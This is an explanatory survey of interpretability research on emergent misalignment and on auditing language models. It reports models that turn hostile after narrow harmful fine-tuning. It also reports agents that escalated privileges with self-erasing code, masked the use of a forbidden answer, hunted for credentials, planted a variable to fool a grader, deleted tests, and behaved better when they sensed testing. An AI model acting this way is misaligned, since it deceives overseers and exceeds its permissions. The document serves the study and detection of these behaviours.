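Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a chat model on texts about invented people. They would vary how often each name appears and whether the texts give the person's birthplace, and include refusals to questions about other unknown people so that the model keeps this habit. In the simplest versions of the two accounts, its replies would be:

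| Name | Birthplace in training | Known-entity account | Missing-basin account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Yes | True | True |
| Frequent | No | False | False |
| Rare | Yes | Refusal | True |
| Rare | No | Refusal | False |

The researchers could then try to correct the false answers by suppressing H-neurons, suppressing known-entity features, or moving the activations towards those from true answers. They would try each change once before the first word of the answer and once just after it. As controls, they would make random changes of the same size. If compliance neurons are the cause, suppressing them should reduce false answers about every subject. If a basin is the cause, small changes should have little effect until they are large enough to move the model out of the basin suddenly, and this should be harder after the first word.

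Researchers would also need to delete the false first word and let the model continue. If it then answered correctly or refused as often as it did before writing that word, the word itself had been sustaining the error. An engineer might then reduce false answers by checking the first few words and sampling again if they are wrong, without changing any activations.

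## Misconduct that spreads from narrow training, explained at each level

In emergent misalignment, training a model on harmful examples from one subject makes it misbehave on almost every subject. Researchers have looked for the cause in neurons, learned features, directions and basins.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect by chance. Betley had fine-tuned a model on insecure code for an unrelated experiment and asked it about its own alignment. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with a reply whose code had a security flaw. When asked about other subjects, the model expressed hostility to humans, recommended violence and gave deceptive advice. Beckmann and Butlin report that it gave such answers to 50% of evaluation questions, compared with 0% for models trained on secure code.

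The 0% matters more than the 50% because it shows that training on code was not enough to cause the hostility. The 50% depends on which questions researchers ask and how they grade the answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a stricter grader for their own experiments at OpenAI. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts, so a wish for more power alone did not qualify.

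Another comparison kept the insecure code but changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for it. Marks and colleagues report that a model trained this way did not become broadly misaligned, which is what their theory of persona selection predicts. Someone who writes insecure code on request is only following instructions, so the code doesn't suggest that they are malicious or careless, as it would if they had slipped it into a stranger's program.

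The effect doesn't depend on code either. Wang and colleagues generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Every field produced broad misalignment. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers to the same questions had no such effect. Reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each reply, also caused misalignment when wrong answers earned high scores.

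*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in models with only half a billion parameters. It also raised the share of coherent replies from 67% in earlier work to 99%, so the hostile answers are unlikely to be just the result of damage to the model.

### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the model's learned features before and after the harmful training, a method they call model diffing. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations on text from its pre-training. They then measured how much each feature's average activation rose on 44 test questions and kept the 1,000 features that rose most.

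A feature's activation can rise without affecting the answers, so the researchers steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features. They chose strengths that made no more than 10% of the replies incoherent. Ten features stood out because they caused misalignment in the original model and reduced it in the fine-tuned models when subtracted.

The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, activates on toxic speech by morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain. The change in its activation separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

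One proposed explanation is that the harmful training strengthens malicious or sarcastic personas from pre-training. Strengthening such a persona makes bad car advice more likely, which lowers the training loss, but it also affects the model's answers about money and politics. Some of the models' written reasoning supports this account. A version of OpenAI's o3-mini without safety training, rewarded for insecure code, referred to a "bad boy persona" in its reasoning. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* reports a partial replication in smaller open models, with features for villains and gaslighting.

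But the misconduct involves more than an "evil persona". Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature did increase factual errors. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice also misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any model's full pattern. Removing one feature might therefore stop the threats but not the bad medical advice.

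The harmful training also seems to weaken features for a helpful assistant, which OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports counteract the effect. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) looks for both increases and decreases in features, and cancels out shifts that come merely from training on a particular subject. If a feature for medicine rises by 0.5 after both good and bad medical training, it scores zero, while a feature for mockery that rises by 0.3 only after the bad training scores 0.3.

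The researchers take the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each field, then select among them by hand. They favour features whose descriptions mention jailbreaks, manipulation or mockery, or, among those that fell, refusal or empathy. This is a sensible way to explain a known problem, but it would be less useful for an unknown one because the researchers choose features that fit what they already suspect.

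### How training can act like steering

Steering and fine-tuning can bring out the same persona, even though steering adds a vector to a model's activations and fine-tuning changes its weights. Beckmann and Butlin point out that a simple LoRA adapter, which changes the weights, can have exactly the same effect as steering.

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W. The smallest possible LoRA adapter, of rank one, adds two vectors p and q, and the output becomes

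Wx + (q · x) p

The adapter can only add p scaled by q · x, which measures how well the input x matches q. Suppose all inputs share a part μ, so that x = μ + d, where d differs between tokens. Then q · x = q · μ + q · d. If q · μ is 2 and q · d stays between −0.1 and 0.1, the adapter adds between 1.9p and 2.1p to the output on every token, whatever the subject. If p points along a direction for malice, this is nearly the same as steering towards malice with constant strength.

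*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* showed that rank-one adapters are enough to cause emergent misalignment. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) provides more direct evidence of a constant shift in activations. It compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning on the first few tokens of random text unrelated to the training. The difference revealed the subject of the training, and adding it to the activations produced text similar in format to the training data. Part of the change is therefore present on unrelated text, but this doesn't mean that all of it is, or that the change consists only of a persona.

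Superposition could explain how a constant shift spreads without any persona. If the model reads a concept along a direction u, adding αv changes that reading by α(u · v). For example, if u and v have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 3v raises the reading along u by 0.9. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) bases its explanation on this kind of overlap. The superposition and persona accounts are compatible if the directions for different kinds of misconduct lie close together because the same characters commit them.

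#### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used contrasting prompts to find a direction for malice without an autoencoder. They started from a plain-language description of a trait, then used one set of prompts to make the model show the trait and another to suppress it. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases, taken at the layer where steering works best (see the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). They extracted vectors for malice, flattery and hallucination, and later for four other traits, including humour.

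According to Beckmann and Butlin, these vectors predicted and controlled the personality changes that fine-tuning caused. The vectors also tended to shift together, so a rise along the malice vector doesn't show that only malice changed.

Engineers can also use a persona vector to check training data before training starts. They project both the replies in the data and the replies the model would have given by itself onto the vector, then compare the averages. If the training replies average 2.5 and the model's own average 0.5, the training will probably push the model towards the trait. The model's own replies are needed as a baseline because some questions produce a high projection whoever answers them.

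Preventative steering adds the malice vector to the model's activations during training, so that the weights learn less of the trait. Suppose the model can fit the data only if its activations move by 3 along the vector. If the engineer adds 2 throughout training, the weights need to supply only 1. When the engineer removes the added vector, the model keeps a shift of 1 instead of 3. The method requires somebody to name the trait in advance, and the arithmetic holds only to the extent that training acts like a constant shift.

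### Neurons that fine-tuning uses again

Shone and Dunlap studied fine-tuned models that were deliberately misaligned, had hidden triggers, or had picked up traits from another model's outputs. They compared each neuron in these models with the same neuron in the original model and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pre-training.

Researchers can compare neurons before and after fine-tuning because fine-tuning keeps the model's architecture. Neuron 500 of a given layer is still neuron 500 after training, and researchers can check whether it responds to the same text and writes the same vector as before. Learned features match automatically only if researchers apply the same dictionary to both models, as Wang and colleagues did. They warn that a dictionary built for the original model may stop fitting after longer training.

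Training that reuses existing neurons could also produce a constant shift. Suppose 40 neurons already write vectors related to contempt or deceit, and training leaves those vectors unchanged but raises each neuron's activation by a similar amount on most tokens. This adds nearly the same vector to the layer's output each time, which looks like a single direction for malice from outside the layer. The neuron account would add which parts of the network produce that direction.

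Shone and Dunlap also used the comparison to build auditing methods that find a trained behaviour from the weights, without needing questions already known to bring it out. This could be an advantage over the OpenAI method, which steers on such questions. But the auditor still has to interpret the changed neurons, and a neuron for contempt might help produce insults in one context and help detect them in another.

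### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model could fit bad medical advice by becoming malicious about medicine alone or malicious in general. Both solutions fit the training data equally well, because every example is about medicine. Which one the model learns therefore depends on which is easier for training to find.

Suppose the probability of giving the bad advice is 1 / (1 + e^(−gs)), where s is the size of the change to the weights and g is how much each unit of change raises the log-odds of that advice. Suppose also that g is 1 for a general shift towards malice and 0.5 for a change restricted to medicine, which has to detect the subject as well as alter the reply.

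| Solution | Probability of bad advice at s = 2 | Loss at s = 2 | Change needed to reach 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 88% | 0.13 | 2 |
| Narrow | 73% | 0.31 | 4 |

At the start of training, the loss also falls twice as fast along the broad solution, so gradient descent favours it.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. According to Beckmann and Butlin's summary, training follows a steeper path to a lower loss when it adjusts persona vectors than when it learns a narrow behaviour. The forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* also reports that the general solution consistently reached a lower loss on the narrow data.

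Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to push training towards a narrower solution by varying the learning rate over time. None of their 29 schedules produced a model that fitted the training data at least as well and was better aligned on other subjects. This is independent support, but it comes from one model and one subject. The schedules changed only how training moved through the loss landscape, and a narrow solution might require different data or an explicit penalty on changes elsewhere.

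Training can easily reach a solution that has no basin of its own, just as a ball rolling downhill passes through places where it would not settle. To test for two basins, researchers could use a penalty to force a model into the narrow solution, then remove the penalty and continue training on the same data. If the model stayed narrow after small changes to its weights, the narrow solution would have its own basin. If it moved steadily towards the broad solution, the two would be points on the same slope.

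### Is the malicious persona hard to leave?

Beckmann and Butlin base their case for a malicious basin partly on where training ends up. Models trained on bad medical advice and models trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports shifted in highly correlated directions. A basin would produce this correlation, but we should also expect it if both datasets favour the same easy direction.

They also argue that the persona is hard to leave, and cite work from Cozmin Ududec's group for the claim that a model which has entered the malicious region during a conversation is difficult to bring back. In *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) put models into a malicious persona through conversation, but the malicious persona they tried to reverse came from fine-tuning, so they did not test this claim.

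In the first experiment, Berczi and colleagues filled a conversation with harmless facts about Hitler's life, such as his birthplace and taste in music, written as the model's own answers. Llama 3.3 70B began to identify as Hitler after about six facts. Its alignment score on other questions also fell, to 20–30% with 32 facts, while GPT-4.1's fell only to 70–80%. The switch was fairly sudden, but the researchers can explain it without a basin. If every fact adds the same amount to the log-odds of a persona, the persona's probability follows an S-shaped curve with a steep middle.

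In the second experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 such facts and then added contrary answers to the conversation, such as that the model wears no glasses because it is an AI. After two passes through the training data, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and the contrary answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, it identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the contrary answers recovered only 14%.

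Simple addition of evidence would also make the later model harder to bring back. A probability of 71% is a log-odds of 0.9, and 99% is a log-odds of 4.6, so the later model would need about five times as much contrary evidence to reach even odds. Fine-tuning also keeps acting on every new token, whatever the conversation contains. The persona's resistance therefore shows how strong the training was, but it is little evidence of whether a conversation can get stuck.

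In one variant, the researchers fine-tuned a model to identify as Hitler only when the prompt contained certain tags. With the tags, it did so 60% of the time. Contrary answers with the same tags lowered this rate to 0%, but contrary answers without them raised it to 72%. This makes the persona look even less like a general trap, because contrary evidence lowered the rate only when it matched the situation in which the model had learned the persona.

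Berczi and colleagues also acknowledge that personas induced by conversation are largely role-play, because models often recognise that they are being asked to imitate someone. Their early experiments suggest that fine-tuning produces a persona the model is less likely to treat as role-play. Results about one kind of persona may therefore not apply to the other.

A better test would lead a model into the persona with twelve facts and then add contrary facts of equal strength. If six facts were enough to enter the persona and their effects simply add, the model should leave after about six contrary ones. If the persona is a basin, leaving should take clearly more. Leaving after about six would count against a basin, and so would a gradual return in which each contrary fact had a similar effect.

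The best available evidence on how easily a model leaves a misaligned basin concerns basins in weight space, and it counts against a deep one. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 35 steps, with about 120 examples, its misalignment score was 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, bringing the score to 0.5%. A model in a deep basin should not leave it after so little training on another subject.

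After 180 steps of the second training, some other kinds of misconduct had not returned to their original level, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Training on another subject may have suppressed the broad persona but left more of the narrow habit of writing insecure code.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* raises a different doubt about the basin account. It tests whether harmful training blurs a model's characters by having the model answer a morality questionnaire while playing many roles. A model that had moved into a stable malicious basin should still be able to play a nurse and a judge differently. If all its characters became erratic or alike, "basin" would be a poor description of the change.

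### Predicting the effect and repairing it

Nobody predicted emergent misalignment at any level of explanation before Betley discovered it by accident. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before the discovery was published found it highly unexpected. The idea that models simulate characters was already several years old, and it makes the result look natural in hindsight. It has since helped make sense of related cases, such as a model that learned archaic names for birds and then said that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

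Once researchers knew about the effect, learned features revealed misalignment earlier than ordinary tests did. Wang and colleagues trained models on different mixes of good and bad examples. Clear misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code, but the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. The feature also became more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test too, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

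The deceptive model is the more convincing case, because something was wrong with it. At 5% bad data, the rise might be a false alarm for that model, although it correctly indicates what more bad data would do. Reading 60 random examples from the dataset is simpler and could give the same warning, since at 5% bad data there is a 95% chance that at least one of them is bad. The feature is more useful when bad examples are hard to recognise, as with subtly wrong medical advice.

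A partly unsupervised version of the method is more promising for unknown problems. When Wang and colleagues compared activations only on the training data, without the test questions, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features whose activations rose most. An auditor reading those 100 descriptions might have become suspicious. But Wang and colleagues already knew what they were looking for, and they point out that theirs was an easy case, with a short training run, a narrow dataset and a prominent change in behaviour.

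Directions can help predict which questions a model will give misaligned answers to after harmful training. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations on test questions before the training could be used to predict its alignment scores on the same questions afterwards. However, researchers need some scores from a model that has already had the training to fit the predictor. The predictor is also better at identifying which answers will be misaligned than at determining whether the training will cause any misalignment.

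Retraining on a small amount of good data was the simplest remedy that worked, and it required no knowledge of the model's internals. Subtracting the toxic persona feature also suppressed misalignment, which is strong evidence for the feature-level explanation, but retraining is easier for a company that has good data.

Internal methods have a clearer advantage when a company wants to keep its training data but avoid the side effects of training on it. A paper listed by MATS, a research training programme, describes CAFT, which removes chosen concepts from a model's activations during fine-tuning. Changes along a removed direction can't lower the loss, so training has to find another solution. CAFT reduced misaligned replies tenfold without changing the data, and the model still learned the intended task. This is also good evidence for the causal account, because removing the concepts thought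 to cause the misalignment prevented most of it.

Inoculation prompting is a remedy that comes from thinking about personas. Engineers keep the bad examples but add an instruction that makes them acceptable, as the request for insecure code did in the comparison, so that the examples no longer imply a malicious character. Engineers don't need to measure activations, but someone does need to know which examples are bad.

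In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on examples of cheating, with an instruction saying that its only goal was to pass the grading script. The model gave misaligned replies 7% of the time, about as often as before training. They then added clean examples with an ordinary instruction until only 20% of the data involved cheating. The rate rose to 16% under the grading-script instruction but did not change under an ordinary one.

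Their explanation is that the clean examples let the model learn when to misbehave. In the first dataset, the cheating instruction was always present, so the model could learn the misconduct as part of the task. In the mixed dataset, only the instruction separated bad examples from good ones, so it became a trigger for misconduct. An engineer who tested the model trained on the mixed dataset only with ordinary prompts would have concluded that the inoculation had worked.

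## Finding and fixing failures in practice

A company investigating its own model may have thousands of transcripts and only a vague idea of what went wrong in them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes such an investigation in detail. The researchers used features from a sparse autoencoder, directions for emotions and personas, and an activation verbalizer, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. They did not regularly use neurons or basins. They analyzed early versions of the model, some of which misbehaved more often than the final one.

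### Features as an alarm during training

The researchers started from a list of worrying concepts, such as deception, cheating and distress, and used contrasting examples to find features for them. During post-training they regularly sampled transcripts and flagged any in which a feature's highest activation was above the 99th percentile for a calibration set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers dropped the groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it, and read the most worrying of the rest.

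The sorting matters because even a high threshold produces many false alarms. If the list had 30 features that fired independently, 26% of ordinary transcripts would exceed the threshold for at least one of them.

In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched the computer for files with the grading criteria. In another, the model lacked a tool for deleting files because of a bug, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing fired. That feature drew attention to a solution that looked valid, though its firing doesn't show that the model felt guilty. Rewarding the solution could have taught the model to ignore implied restrictions more generally, as in emergent misalignment.

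Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems that this monitoring had revealed, so features changed what the developer did, but the card doesn't report how many of these problems a monitor that read only the transcripts would have caught. Features also had no visible part in Anthropic's biggest decision about the model, which was to withhold it from general release because of its ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

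Features were less useful for explaining why training had made some misconduct more common. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions had increased most during post-training. The researchers could not trace the increase to particular features, partly because a feature's effect on behaviour often changed as training went on. In some cases they found the cause by searching the training data for phrases or commands from the misconduct.

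#### Accident or cover-up

Features can also help when a transcript can be interpreted innocently or less innocently. In one session, an early version of the model lacked permission to edit some files. It added code to a configuration file so that the code would run with privileges the model wasn't supposed to have, and designed the code to disable itself afterwards. The reason given in a comment was to keep later file comparisons clean, which is plausible. But features for concealment and strategic manipulation fired as the model wrote and ran the code.

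In another session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that the search was too broad by accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the answer with an artificially wide margin of error to make it look less suspicious.

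The useful evidence here is when the features fired, because the timing separates the search from what followed. It is weaker evidence of intent, because a feature for concealment might fire on any code that erases its own traces, whatever the reason for writing it.

### When a correct label leads to the wrong repair

In another session, the model had to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but had no credentials for signing. When the user insisted that it had done this before, it searched the computer for access tokens and finally tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" fired several times, most strongly when the model proposed tools for reading that memory, which fits the label.

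The feature could promote risky actions, in which case suppressing it should make the model safer, or it could work as a warning, in which case suppressing it should make the model more reckless and amplifying it should help. In the experiment, both changes reduced the search for credentials. When the feature was suppressed, the model didn't consider searching the memory and continued by ordinary means. Amplifying the feature made the model more likely to call the task unsafe and refuse. In some other settings, moderate amplification made misconduct more common, and only stronger amplification led to refusals.

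Anthropic suggests that a low activation of the feature makes the risky idea more salient, while a high activation also adds a negative association that leads the model to refuse. Suppose the model doesn't consider the risky action when the activation is below 1, takes it between 1 and 2, and refuses above 2.

| Change to the activation | Prompt that starts at 0.5 | Prompt that starts at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
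| −1 | Not considered | Not considered |
| None | Not considered | Risky action |
| +1 | Risky action | Refusal |
| +2 | Refusal | Refusal |

Adding 1 prevents the risky action on one prompt and causes it on the other. The label is correct in every cell, and a monitor could use it, but an engineer also needs to know where the activation starts and what later layers do with it.

The effects of steering with emotion directions were even harder to predict from the labels. The researchers took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without being asked. They cut each session off just before that action and let the model continue. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while steering towards frustration, paranoia, or a cautious or perfectionist persona made them rarer. This is probably because steering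 towards positive emotions made the model stop to think less often before acting. In unsteered sessions too, positive emotion directions were more active just before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought, which makes it less likely that the effect is only a side effect of steering.

Engineers can look at a feature's connections as well as its label. In a preliminary note in the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering with it will change the model's behaviour. Two features could have the same description even though later layers use only one of them, as with neurons A and B in the earlier example of abusive users.

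### Does the model behave better when it is tested?

An audit is misleading if the model recognises it and behaves differently. To look for this in Mythos Preview, the researchers applied the activation verbalizer to the colon just before each reply. After excluding scenarios that mentioned testing, they found that 7.6% of turns showed awareness of being tested, mostly without any mention of it in the model's output, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In internal coding sessions, about 0.3% showed awareness. A probe trained on contrasting prompts agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

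The researchers then subtracted directions for being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when unobserved. Misconduct in the audits rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with users who wanted to misuse it. Deception and power-seeking changed little. Even then, the model misbehaved less than the unmodified Claude Opus 4.6.

This gives auditors a rough estimate of how much their tests overstate a model's good behavior, and they needed only a direction to get it. But the direction for being tested may overlap with a more general suspicion of the user, which also helps a model refuse harmful requests. If so, some of the increase in misuse would have occurred even if the model had not been behaving better because it was being tested.

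The verbalizer also revealed signs that the model was aware of a grader, which the autoencoder missed. During training, the model was told to complete a task without macros. It used them anyway and added an unused variable, "No_macro_used=True". The verbalizer's descriptions of these tokens mentioned misleading an automatic checker, although the model had written nothing about one. In a second case, the model deleted a test file, and the descriptions of about 10% of tokens referred to grading. The researchers found no feature for awareness of a grader in that case, and suspect that their dictionary was too small to include one. They didn't test whether this awareness affected what the model did.

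Digital Applied (2026) reports a higher figure from the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In coding environments where cheating the grader was a particular risk, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded. This awareness mostly affected how the model presented its work, not the code itself.

### Translating activations into words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how an activation verbalizer works. It is a copy of the model under study. Researchers insert an activation vector h into its prompt in place of a token's embedding, and the verbalizer writes a short description. A second copy, cut off at the layer that h came from, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector as ĥ. Training reduces

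loss = |h − ĥ|²

The two models form an autoencoder, with a paragraph of text in the middle instead of a list of feature activations. Both are first trained on summaries written by Claude. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The trained autoencoders explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

The loss rewards a description for helping the second model rebuild the vector, whether or not the description is true. If a passage is about Korean royal records, naming a particular king may help even if the passage never mentions him. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many such inventions. Claims about a passage's general theme were more often correct than claims about details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones.

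#### From a description to a cause

The method's best practical result came from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation, Russian appeared in the descriptions well before the model switched to it. The only obvious clue in the conversation was a later reference to vodka, and the model still switched when the researchers replaced vodka with champagne. They suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

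In a second case, researchers used features to test a hypothesis drawn from descriptions. Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and ignored the tool. An attribution graph built from learned features supported this, showing that the earlier answer influenced the final one more than the tool's output did.

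#### Does the unit still matter?

An investigator can use a verbalizer without first choosing a dictionary of features or naming a concept, so the choice of unit matters less for forming a first hypothesis. The investigator still has to choose a layer. In a model with a hidden objective, descriptions from a verbalizer trained just before the middle layer mentioned the objective, while descriptions from one trained two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned only some of the behaviour the objective caused.

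The investigator also has to choose which tokens to describe, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Describing every token in a 40-turn conversation with 300 tokens per turn would take 6 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. A learned feature or a probe takes much less compute, so it is better suited to constant monitoring.

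The choice of unit matters as much for fixing failures as for finding them. Researchers can edit the verbalizer's description of an activation, convert the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steer the model with the difference. The repair is therefore an ordinary steering vector specified in words. Replacing references to a rabbit with references to a mouse changed the rhyme Opus 4.6 had planned for a poem, but only about half the time. The description doesn't show which part of the activation it came from, and the verbalizer may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. It may also miss information that a model can use but can't put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

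### Auditors with and without internal tools

To compare auditing methods fairly, researchers need models with known faults. In an early test of this kind, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it without knowing the objective. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gave the same challenge to an AI agent with interpretability tools, and Anthropic used such agents in its audits of Claude 4.

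Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the comparison much larger in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or arguing against AI regulation. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of implanting it with two ways of training the model not to confess it. An AI agent then audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent could always chat with the model, and it succeeded if any of its final guesses at the hidden behaviour, up to ten per audit, was right.

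With chat alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this to more than 50% without using the model's internals. In these tools, another model wrote a wide range of prompts, ran them all on the audited model and returned the results. Autoencoder features helped less.

The averages hide some large differences. For one group of models that argued against AI regulation, the agent always failed with chat alone but succeeded 88% of the time with an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about activations. Features also helped with this behaviour. Several of the features most active on 50 general prompts concerned AI governance, although the prompts didn't, and this helped the agent choose its questions.

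Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools which produced good evidence on their own often didn't help the agent. The agent might use a tool only a few times, follow a false lead, or see the hidden behaviour and dismiss it as incidental. A poor result for features on this benchmark may therefore reflect how the agent used them. The result still matters, because a developer deciding whether to release a model needs the whole process to work.

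#### When reading the training data is enough

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared verbalizers with features on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned to exploit known errors in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's replies during training. The model had been trained on invented documents describing those errors, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. To succeed, an auditing agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors.

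With verbalizers, the agent could succeed even without access to the training data. Autoencoder features didn't reliably help, whichever other tools the agent had. They revealed particular habits, including the chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. The comparison favours verbalizers partly because their training started from a copy of the audited model, which had already learned about the invented documents, while the autoencoder could learn only from general text.

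When the agent could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, it often found them almost immediately, and the verbalizer added nothing. When it could search all the training data, it mostly looked in the wrong part, and the verbalizer helped. Verbalizers helped explain the bad habits the agent found but didn't help it find more of them.

An auditor who also has the original model can look for what fine-tuning changed. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes keeping only the strongest single direction in each matrix of weight changes. This isolates the implanted behaviour, which suggests fine-tuning concentrates it in very few directions. That fits the earlier finding that a rank-one adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment. The method may work less well for faults that develop gradually over a long training run.

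### Neurons as ready-made detectors

Shone and Dunlap note that few current interpretability tools use neurons. They tested whether neurons could be used for the same tasks in open models, without training a second model or collecting labelled examples. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using three kinds of evidence: the passages that activated them most, automatic descriptions of them, and J-lens readouts of the concepts their output vectors promote.

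The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore most useful early in an investigation, before labelled examples exist. If a chatbot starts to fail in a new way, an engineer could monitor a few neurons on the first day, use them to collect examples, and then train a better classifier.

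For steering, neurons' output vectors performed about as well as trained methods, which is a good result for vectors that require no extra training. They may not be the best way to control a model, though, because prompting worked better than all the trained steering methods in AxBench.

Their comparison of neurons before and after fine-tuning, described earlier, also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also found that most methods for unlearning hazardous knowledge seem to hide it instead of removing it. These results come from open models, and many of the faults were introduced deliberately, so the results don't yet show that studying neurons would have changed a decision about a commercial model.

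Better readouts may improve the choice of neurons. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many tokens, including some that contribute mostly noise. In the October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe a version that groups similar activations first and largely discards the groups with poor readouts. This version identifies the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably.

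### From complete explanations to useful ones

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had shifted over the previous year from ambitious reverse engineering to working directly on safety problems. The team chooses problems it is particularly well suited to and judges its progress by empirical results. The same team ran the disappointing tests of autoencoders described earlier.

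Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its long-term aim had been to split models into interpretable parts and describe how those parts produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now puts more weight on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring for misconduct that a model doesn't put into words. The team also studies how models think and generalise at several levels of abstraction.

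Investigators now have real incidents to study. Lindsey mentions AI systems carrying out cyberattacks on real people and organisations, and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted and what in its situation influenced it. They can use a feature for one incident and a direction or a verbal description for another, without first deciding which unit is fundamental.

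A monitor that works for reasons nobody understands may fail when conditions change, for example when the next model represents the same concept differently.

The other main reason is that newer models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The tools that did best on AuditBench relied on hidden behaviours showing up in the model's replies, given enough prompts. They would be much less useful against a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test and doesn't write that it has recognised one.
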